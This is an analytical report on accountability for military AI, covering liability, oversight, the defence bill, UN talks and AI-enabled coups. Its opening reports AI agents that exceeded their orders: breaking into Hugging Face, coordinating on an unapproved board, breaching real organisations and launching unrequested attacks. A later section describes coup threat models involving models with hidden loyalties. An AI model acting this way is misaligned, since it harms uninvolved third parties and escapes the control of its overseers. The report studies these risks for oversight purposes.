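Commanders who use AI agents now have plenty of warning that an agent may exceed its orders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's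 *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured how often AI models carry out unrequested attacks on targets outside their assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent. A cyber commander who gives a similar agent a goal and an internet connection should foresee that it may attack a third party, such as a hospital that uses the same software as the enemy.

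These incidents are weaker evidence about the lorry because they involved agents on computer networks, not software that recognises vehicles. Evidence of the colonel's foresight would therefore come mainly from tests of her own system. The incidents would also be more useful in a court-martial for negligence than at the ICC, because foreseeing a risk does not amount to intending the harm.

### Making the state pay

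The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm done by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. Article 4 of the United Nations' articles on state responsibility already provides a basis for this, because it makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that autonomy complicates individual responsibility but not the responsibility of the state. Once it was clear which state's missile had hit a lorry, that state's responsibility would not depend on whether a person or a program had picked the target.

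In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the plane for a diving fighter, although the ship's automated combat system correctly showed it climbing. Nobody faced a court-martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

That settlement followed a case Iran brought at the International Court of Justice. The court can normally hear a claim only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The driver's relatives would have little chance in American courts either, because the law allowing people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Congress lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments for civilian deaths, but a family can't demand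 one.

Claiming compensation is also hard without evidence. After the strike on the school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Military Times reported. By September the Pentagon had still not released its findings. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* observes that a state can know who did what and still tell its public nothing.

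War torts would meet a practical need that criminal law does not, since the driver's children need money whether or not anyone goes to prison. They would only partly meet Sparrow's demand that someone explain the decision to kill, and taxpayers would pay, rather than the officers who set the pace. A scheme that also made the government publish an account of each failure would be considerably better.

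### When criminal law reaches contractors

If a company engineer working at the colonel's headquarters had lowered the minimum score at which the software lists a target, the list would have included more launchers and more farm lorries.

Since 2006 the military code has covered civilians who serve with or accompany American forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation. In 2012 the highest military court upheld the conviction under this rule of an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter, the first civilian to be court-martialed since the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court has often refused to let the military try American civilians, so a citizen would have strong grounds to contest such a trial.

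Civilian prosecutors can use the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act to charge Pentagon contractors, and some contractors of other agencies, with serious federal crimes committed abroad. They used it to prosecute four Blackwater security guards for their part in a 2007 shooting that killed at least 14 civilians in Baghdad. A jury convicted all four, but Trump pardoned them in 2020.

Those guards had fired the shots themselves, whereas the engineer changed a number, perhaps from an office in California, where that Act does not apply. Other federal laws, including the one on war crimes, would cover him there, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that he meant to help kill civilians or had the state of mind required for a lesser crime.

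Federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for officials, including commanding military forces and directing intelligence operations. A contractor may write and maintain software and analyse drone video, but may not decide to attack. The engineer who lowers the score formally complies with this rule, although his change may put dozens of extra people at risk. An officer should approve such settings in writing, as with a change to the rules on opening fire.

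### Defences against civil claims

Suppliers have two long-standing defences. *Yearsley*, a Supreme Court case from 1940, protects a contractor that did what the government validly told it to do. *Boyle*, from 1988, concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch would not open under water. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that the manufacturer knew about and the government did not.

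Several lower courts went further and blocked almost any claim connected with combat. After the Vincennes disaster, victims' families sued the companies that had built the ship's combat system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended such a broad rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Fluor, a military contractor, had employed an Afghan at Bagram Airfield who was secretly working for the Taliban. In 2016 he built a suicide vest on the base with Fluor's tools and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber as its contract required.

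The court ruled six to three that Hencely could sue under South Carolina law, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such cases would make soldiers testify about sensitive operations and judges examine combat decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Congress could pass a law restoring contractors' broader protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

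An AI supplier that hid its model's error rate or ignored the Pentagon's testing rules now faces a greater risk of liability. A supplier that removed a safeguard because the Pentagon demanded it may be better protected than one that removed it voluntarily. The any-lawful-use clause makes this less clear because it permits many uses without requiring any particular one. *Boyle* is also hard to apply to software that changes every month, because a court would have to decide which version the government had approved.

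### The Abu Ghraib case against CACI

Victims outside the United States have lost one of their few ways to sue a contractor. In 2008, three Iraqis whom American forces had held at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators there. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims over violations of international law.

In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and other cruel treatment. It awarded each plaintiff $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict two to one on 12 March 2026.

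The verdict was overturned because of *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about surveillance technology. The plaintiffs said that Cisco had helped the Chinese government find and persecute them for their religion. On 23 June the court held that judges may not create new claims for violations of international norms under the 1789 statute. It left open only the three old categories of piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The court also held that a separate law on torture does not cover companies or people who merely help the torturer.

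The three plaintiffs tried to fit their case against CACI into the remaining grounds for suit. They argued that the company resembled pirates because it had sought profit through cruelty without lawful authority, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment on 28 August and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. "We trusted a U.S. jury with our stories, and they believed us," said Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, in a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026).

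The ruling means that the men no longer have a claim under this statute, but it did not find CACI innocent. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse at Abu Ghraib, while no CACI employee ever faced criminal charges. The family in the lorry case would now have to sue under ordinary state law, as Hencely did, and persuade an American judge that it applies to a death in a foreign war. The Cisco plaintiffs are also pursuing state-law claims.

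### Engineers beside units and Detachment 201

Companies such as Palantir send engineers to work alongside the units that use their software. An engineer who sees an analyst struggle with a map can fix it that afternoon, but working alongside the unit also makes the engineer's legal position less certain. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Repairing a server probably does not count as direct participation, but adjusting software to pick out a particular target during a battle might.

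The Army has instead commissioned some technology executives as officers. In June 2025 it announced a reserve unit called Detachment 201 (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025) and made four executives lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who previously led research at OpenAI. An executive from Cloudflare, another from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and a former AI leader at Facebook joined in June 2026. The Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

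The officers serve part-time and keep their civilian careers. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) reports that the first four have advised on munitions supplies, autonomous systems and defences against drones. They have also spent time with units.

Critics object that these officers can influence a customer of their own companies. Meta was starting to develop military headsets with Anduril when Bosworth joined, and the Army signed its ten-year agreement with Palantir two months after it commissioned Sankar. A competitor might suspect from the timing that either man influenced a contract, although the timing does not show this. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* says this concern is growing.

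At first the Army mainly answered that the executives would not make purchasing decisions. A spokesman later told DefenseScoop that they must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Lawyers review each task, and the law bars the officers from choosing suppliers. The Army's chief technology officer said that Sankar is not allowed to work on AI programmes in his reserve role and that he has advised on managing talent.

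These are real safeguards, and the restriction on Sankar is stricter than many critics assumed. They work best for decisions about a single contract. The federal conflict-of-interest law generally does not cover broad policy, and a recommendation that the Army buy more autonomous systems could help a whole industry without naming a company. The disclosures are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers have set the right limits. The Army could publish a list of each officer's tasks with little risk to security.

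A commission also changes who can punish an executive for a mistake. On duty, he is subject to the military code and a commander's orders, but back at the company he answers to its managers and ordinary law, even if he is working on the same software.

| Actor | Main rules | Who can prosecute or sue | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | War-crimes law, military code, duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders | Military prosecutors, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction | Carelessness is rarely a war crime, and the military seldom prosecutes it |
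| Commander | Command responsibility, and liability for her own decisions | Military prosecutors, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction | A machine cannot commit the crime that a subordinate must have committed |
| Legal adviser | Law on accomplices, military code, professional rules | Military prosecutors and professional bodies | Honest advice may rest on an incomplete summary |
| Contractor's employee | Federal criminal law and, in the field, the military code | Federal prosecutors, sometimes military ones | Intent is hard to prove against someone who only changed a setting |
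| Developer or other supplier | State negligence and product-liability law | Injured people | Defences for work the government directed, and few claims open to foreign victims |
| Detachment 201 officer | Conflict-of-interest law and, on duty, the military code | Federal and military prosecutors | Broad policy advice can benefit an employer |
| State | International law on state responsibility | Other states | Courts need the state's consent, and the evidence is often secret |

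## Inspectors, legislators, judges and treaties

Finding out why an American missile hit a farmer's lorry requires the military's records of what the software recommended and how the officer checked it. Lawyers, inspectors, legislators and judges can sometimes see such records, but few of them can stop an attack. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has removed many of the officials who do this work inside the government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and have promised many more investigations.

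| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | The target file, usually before the attack | Nothing, because they only advise the commander |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most department records, including secret ones | Documents and testimony, but not changes in policy |
| Armed services committees of Congress | Secret briefings, and whatever they obtain by request or subpoena | Testimony and documents, and changes in law if both chambers agree |
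| Intelligence committees of Congress | Most intelligence programmes, behind closed doors | The same |
| Surveillance court | What the government files with it | Changes to surveillance that needs its approval |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence from both sides, unless the government keeps it secret | Orders that bind officials |
| United Nations weapons talks | What states choose to disclose | Nothing without the agreement of all 128 member states |

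### Lawyers and inspectors inside the Pentagon

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a judge advocate general, a senior officer who leads the service's lawyers. Federal law forbids other officials to interfere with their independent legal advice, but it does not stop the president from replacing them. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the Army's and the Air Force's top lawyers and asked for candidates for the Navy's post. He said the officers he was replacing were not well suited to the job, and that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks".

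A defence secretary may reasonably want advisers he trusts. But a captain who doubts the evidence on a target will have noticed what happened to two generals and may raise that doubt less firmly. In 2025 Hegseth also approved a plan to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the immigration courts, which had a huge backlog. That could leave fewer lawyers to read target files.

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside, and reports to its head and to Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 of them on 24 January 2025, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The White House cited "changing priorities" in its emails, and Trump called such dismissals very common. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken this law, but she did not reinstate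 the inspectors, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

It took nearly a year to appoint Storch's successor. Just Security reports concerns that the new inspector general may not be politically independent, because of his actions and his earlier ties to the Trump administration.

The office did investigate Hegseth himself in the meantime, and reported in December 2025 that he had broken department policy by sending details of a coming strike in Yemen from his personal phone. He had declined an interview and sent a written statement, and he called the report an exoneration. A secretary can also stop an investigation that would endanger national security, though he must explain the decision to Congress.

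### The May 2026 review of the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon started a programme to prevent, record and learn from harm to civilians in 2022. Congress passed a law requiring one part of it, a training and analysis hub called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. At the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office, the inspector general's staff decided to review the programme. They published their *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* in May 2026.

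Military Times reported that the reviewers found the programme had lost staff or moved them to other jobs. The department had stopped funding the platform that held data on civilian harm, and the senior steering committee no longer met. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the programme, possibly in breach of federal law.

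Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reported that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the legal requirement. The Pentagon began dismantling the programme without waiting for a repeal. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now." Hegseth thinks more broadly that earlier leaders restricted soldiers too much, and he told commanders in September 2025 that he wanted no more "overbearing rules of engagement".

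The data lost to the cuts could have helped to show whether the AI software made mistakes. On the day the review came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have been used for this. The Pentagon centre's former head of harm assessments told the outlet that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

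In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the department unable to comply with the law, according to The Intercept (2026). The letter could not force him to restore what was cut. The inspector general can recommend that the department rebuild the platform but cannot make it spend the money.

### Investigations of strikes

No published official investigation appears to have examined whether AI contributed to a strike that killed civilians. The closest case is the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, where the only public finding, which is preliminary, is that US forces probably fired the missile. The suggestion that Maven picked the school comes from the House Democrats' question to the Pentagon, not from investigators.

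An investigation could settle the question fairly quickly if Maven kept good records. Investigators would look for the school's coordinates in the system's list of suggested targets, then check the date of the source that described the building as part of a naval compound. If a planner had added the school from an old paper list, Maven might have had nothing to do with it. The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties would not necessarily reveal the answer, because the law does not require the report to cover AI.

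A new inquiry might produce better evidence. On 11 May the DoW Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command chooses and attacks targets. The command covers the Caribbean, where American forces have been destroying boats they say were carrying drugs. The evaluation's title does not mention AI, but evaluators who follow a target through the whole process should be able to see which software the command used.

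### The 2027 defence bill

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would turn much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law. A defence secretary can now rewrite the directive alone, but would need an act of Congress to change the parts that became law.

The draft keeps the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific duties, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select a target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

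The draft also calls for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, an idea that Senator Mark Kelly championed (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The phrase leaves open which human is responsible, so it would not settle who was to blame in the lorry case.

The draft's record-keeping requirement is probably its most useful part, because an inspector, a court-martial or a committee could all use the records. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the necessary job of testing whether the safeguards work, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to shrink to about 45 people, saying that its work duplicated other testing and that the change would save $300 million a year.

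The committee's draft tells the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft would also have the department set up a system for using AI agents throughout its work.

The House text puts more emphasis on speed. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, it would create a framework for quickly putting new models on the department's AI platforms, and a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Since both chambers want some kind of incident reporting, that provision is more likely than most to reach the final law.

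The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A week earlier, a motion to start debating the Senate's version had received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, and the Senate never returned to the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees have since been negotiating a compromise. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the final text could appear within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, as they have with every such bill for half a century.

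If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire and the new Congress starts again. That might not hurt the rules on autonomous weapons, because the Senate draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is the Democrat in line to chair the Senate committee.

Congress can also withhold money to get answers. Its 2026 defence law withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the committees unedited video of the boat strikes. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that the Senate's 2027 draft would similarly limit some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Lawmakers could use the same method to seek records of AI-assisted strikes.

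### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Gillibrand, want the Pentagon to know more about the companies that supply its AI. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from October 2026, would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent lists the main duties:

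- Companies would report national-security incidents, such as a theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them.
- They would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.
- At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

The information would include who has access to a model's weights and training, past attempts to steal or sabotage the model, and occasions when it evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. This would have covered an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, if OpenAI judged it material.

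That judgement is a weak point in the bill, because the seven days start only when the company finds a problem material, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. The $100 million threshold could be another. If it counted only money the department had committed, and not a contract's ceiling, it might miss some of the most important suppliers.

The bill deals with developers' security more than with soldiers' conduct. A company cannot report that an officer approved targets in 20 seconds if it cannot see what happens on the classified network. The reports would also go to the Pentagon, which buys the models and wants them quickly, so the public might never hear of a serious fault. Sending copies to the armed services committees would make it harder for the Pentagon to ignore such a fault.

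### A new majority and an order to contractors

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The Pentagon could ignore the House Democrats who asked about Maven and the school because they were in the minority, but a single committee chair could issue a subpoena on the same question.

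Smith has said that oversight will be the top priority for Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee. He wants more public testimony from senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee, and a close look at contracts with private companies, Greenberg Traurig reports. It is less clear who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on the subject, but some future chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

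Trump responded before the new members arrived. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones. The order applies to tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The same week, the White House counsel told agencies to get permission before agreeing to appear before Congress.

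According to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the order's rationale is that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they cannot trust that it will stay confidential. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, which protects confidential deliberations at the top of government. But a test report on how often software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher is hard to describe as confidential advice to the president.

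Lawyers at three firms said that the order does not override Congress's power to issue subpoenas or hold people in contempt, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. The order sets no deadline for officials to review a request, so they could delay an answer for months. One firm also questioned whether the order covers requests from the Government Accountability Office, which has produced some of the best public information on military AI. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contract for complying with Congress.

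An AI company that receives a subpoena may therefore have to choose between contempt of Congress and losing a customer. If the administration refuses to comply, Congress can sue, but the case may take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021.

### Intelligence agencies and purchased data

The Senate and House each have an intelligence committee that works mostly in secret. The law requires the president to keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although he can choose to tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action. The committees help set the intelligence agencies' budgets. They can ask the CIA which models it uses and how often the models make mistakes, but they usually cannot tell voters the answers.

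Legislators also rely heavily on the agencies' honesty. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed a computer network that Senate investigators were using to study the CIA's torture of prisoners. An agency might find it even easier to withhold an AI system's logs, because a committee can't ask for logs it doesn't know exist.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, who usually hear only the government's side. They decide whether agents may spy on a particular person inside the United States. Since 2008 they have also reviewed the general rules for collecting foreigners' messages from American companies, without approving each target. The court can demand changes, but it learns of most violations from the government. An opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of this data. Justice Department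 auditors had helped uncover these searches.

Most American spying abroad happens without court approval. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, lets agencies collect foreign intelligence under rules that the attorney general has approved. They may pick up Americans' calls and messages in the process. Neither this order nor the 2008 law was written for software that can read everything an agency has collected. With such software, an agency can now learn far more from the same stored messages.

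The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created to review these programmes and report publicly where it could. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the next year. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. Government lawyers argued that the Constitution lets him remove such officials at will. A judge ruled the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

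These checks largely do not cover purchased data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records gathered from apps, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy them. In 2023 the Director of National Intelligence released a study that warned such data could reveal intimate details of people's lives and advised agencies to catalogue what they were buying.

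Suppose an analyst buys location data for a million phones and asks a model to find every phone that was near both a protest and a particular mosque. The model then matches those phones to home addresses and writes a short profile of each owner. Internal rules limit what an agency may keep about Americans and forbid spying on people solely for their political views. But no judge has to approve the search in advance, and no outside body routinely sees it afterwards. Anthropic raised this problem in its dispute with the Pentagon.

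In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The 2027 defence bill may not help much either. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate draft's protections for Americans against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

### Britain's Parliament

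British law is stricter on this point. Britain's main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, need a warrant to keep and examine large sets of personal data, including data they bought. A senior judge normally has to approve the warrant. A 2024 law loosened the rules for data in which people expect little privacy. The warrant requirement does not apply to the armed forces.

Parliament's oversight is weaker than Congress's. The nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but the prime minister nominates them and can remove passages from their reports. They normally cannot examine an operation until it has finished. In May 2025 the committee complained that it was short of money and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controlled its staff.

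The Ministry of Defence can also withhold information from Parliament. It accidentally exposed the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, and in 2023 it obtained a court order that stopped anyone from revealing the leak. Ministers did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, which learned of it when a judge lifted the order in July 2025. Congress has more legal power to demand such information and can block funding until it arrives, though that works only if the majority wants to confront the president.

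### Secrecy, standing and deference in court

A judge can give orders that a minister or general must obey, but most people harmed by military AI will never obtain one. The US government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised this state-secrets privilege in 1953, when the widows of three men killed in an Air Force plane crash asked for the accident report. Decades later, relatives found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

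People who sue must also show that the government has harmed them or is about to, a requirement called standing. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone was listening to them. AI makes standing even harder to prove, because a person whose name appears in a model's summary of purchased data will probably never find out.

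Judges also tend to defer to the president on military decisions. American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, and its owner sued over the government's claims that he had links to terrorists. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear the case because it would have had to judge whether the attack was justified. Courts would probably also refuse to hear a suit from an owner whose factory was on a target list because of a software error.

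Contract disputes such as Anthropic's are easier to bring, because the supplier has the documents and can show what it lost. Civilians may now find it harder to win broad orders against the government, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that judges generally cannot block a policy for everyone when only a few people have sued. Groups can still bring class actions.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

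Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The convention has no inspectors and no way to examine a country's weapons software.

A group of 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia had put even a non-binding text in doubt. The countries then met in Geneva from 16 November for a five-yearly conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations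 to begin by the end of 2026.

The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an accord by 2028. The Swiss chairman said some governments had refused to accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

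The United States had proposed five more years of talks on a voluntary agreement. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarised Newsweek's report on the proposal, the United States argued that governments can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create one set of rules for countries that ratify it and another for those that do not. The newsletter also cites a Guardian report that Britain preferred a voluntary agreement.

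Voluntary rules do not resolve the fair concern about two sets of rules, because a country can ignore those too. Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the consensus system, as Canada and other countries did with landmines, and more than 120 states signed that ban in 1997. The United States never joined, but it cut its stockpile. The ban has since weakened somewhat, because Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it in response to the threat from Russia.

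AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations before the November meeting. If the talks stall again, those seven countries could try to organise a separate treaty. It would pressure arms makers and armies that fight alongside its members, but would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

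Even a treaty that every country joined might leave out much of the AI that armies use now. A government could argue that its rules did not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender because a person approved their recommendations, however quickly.

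## Preventing misuse by those who command the machines

Inspectors, legislators and judges command no troops. A leader has to respect their decisions only as long as soldiers and officials would rather obey the law than him. If machines took over enough of the work of soldiers and officials, a president or general could ignore a court and still have a force to command.

### How AI could make a coup easier

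The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, with Lukas Finnveden. They point out that nobody has been able to seize a country alone, because soldiers have to occupy the parliament, police have to arrest opponents, and officials have to keep paying salaries. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody, and each extra recruit raises the plotter's risk of exposure. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of this work without needing to be persuaded, so the plotter would need far fewer helpers.

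One of the three risk factors the paper names is AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders rather than to the institution or the law. If an army replaced the guards around its capital with armed robots that obey the head of state, the robots might behave perfectly for years and then close the parliament on his orders.

Another risk is hidden loyalty, in which someone trains a model to secretly serve them while appearing to serve its owner. A plotter has to win over soldiers one by one, but a single corrupted model could run in every vehicle an army owns. If that model helped train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on.

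The last is exclusive access to the best systems. A small group with a much stronger model than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup or break into government computers, while the police had only older models for defense. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario that begins inside an AI company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased model to gather power.

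In an interview during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits, Dario Amodei said that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons might remove those protections. Salon quoted the interview in *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026).

No army today could occupy a capital with machines alone. But Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that misuse becomes a danger well before machines replace all soldiers, because the danger depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. He gives the example of a crewed aircraft that directs several autonomous drones, each replacing a pilot who could have questioned an order.

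AI may change surveillance sooner than combat. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, any of whom could have leaked or lost a file. A model that reads messages and writes profiles could do a large part of that work with a much smaller staff.

### When soldiers refused, and when they did not

Reluctant soldiers helped end martial law in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not complied, though Yoon denied giving the order. Lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it attributed this outcome partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly, which robots programmed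 to clear the building would not have done.

In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But one person's refusal is often not enough. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him.

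Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, on 11 September 1973. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). One army chief who opposed intervention had died after a kidnapping attempt in 1970, and another had resigned less than three weeks before the coup. Machines that obeyed only the elected president might have saved Allende.

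Human soldiers are therefore a real but unreliable check on the misuse of military power. Automation would make it harder for soldiers to overthrow a lawful government, but easier for the head of that government to overthrow the constitution.

People can also correct a machine's errors. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning equipment reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts. Sunlight on clouds had set off the false alert.

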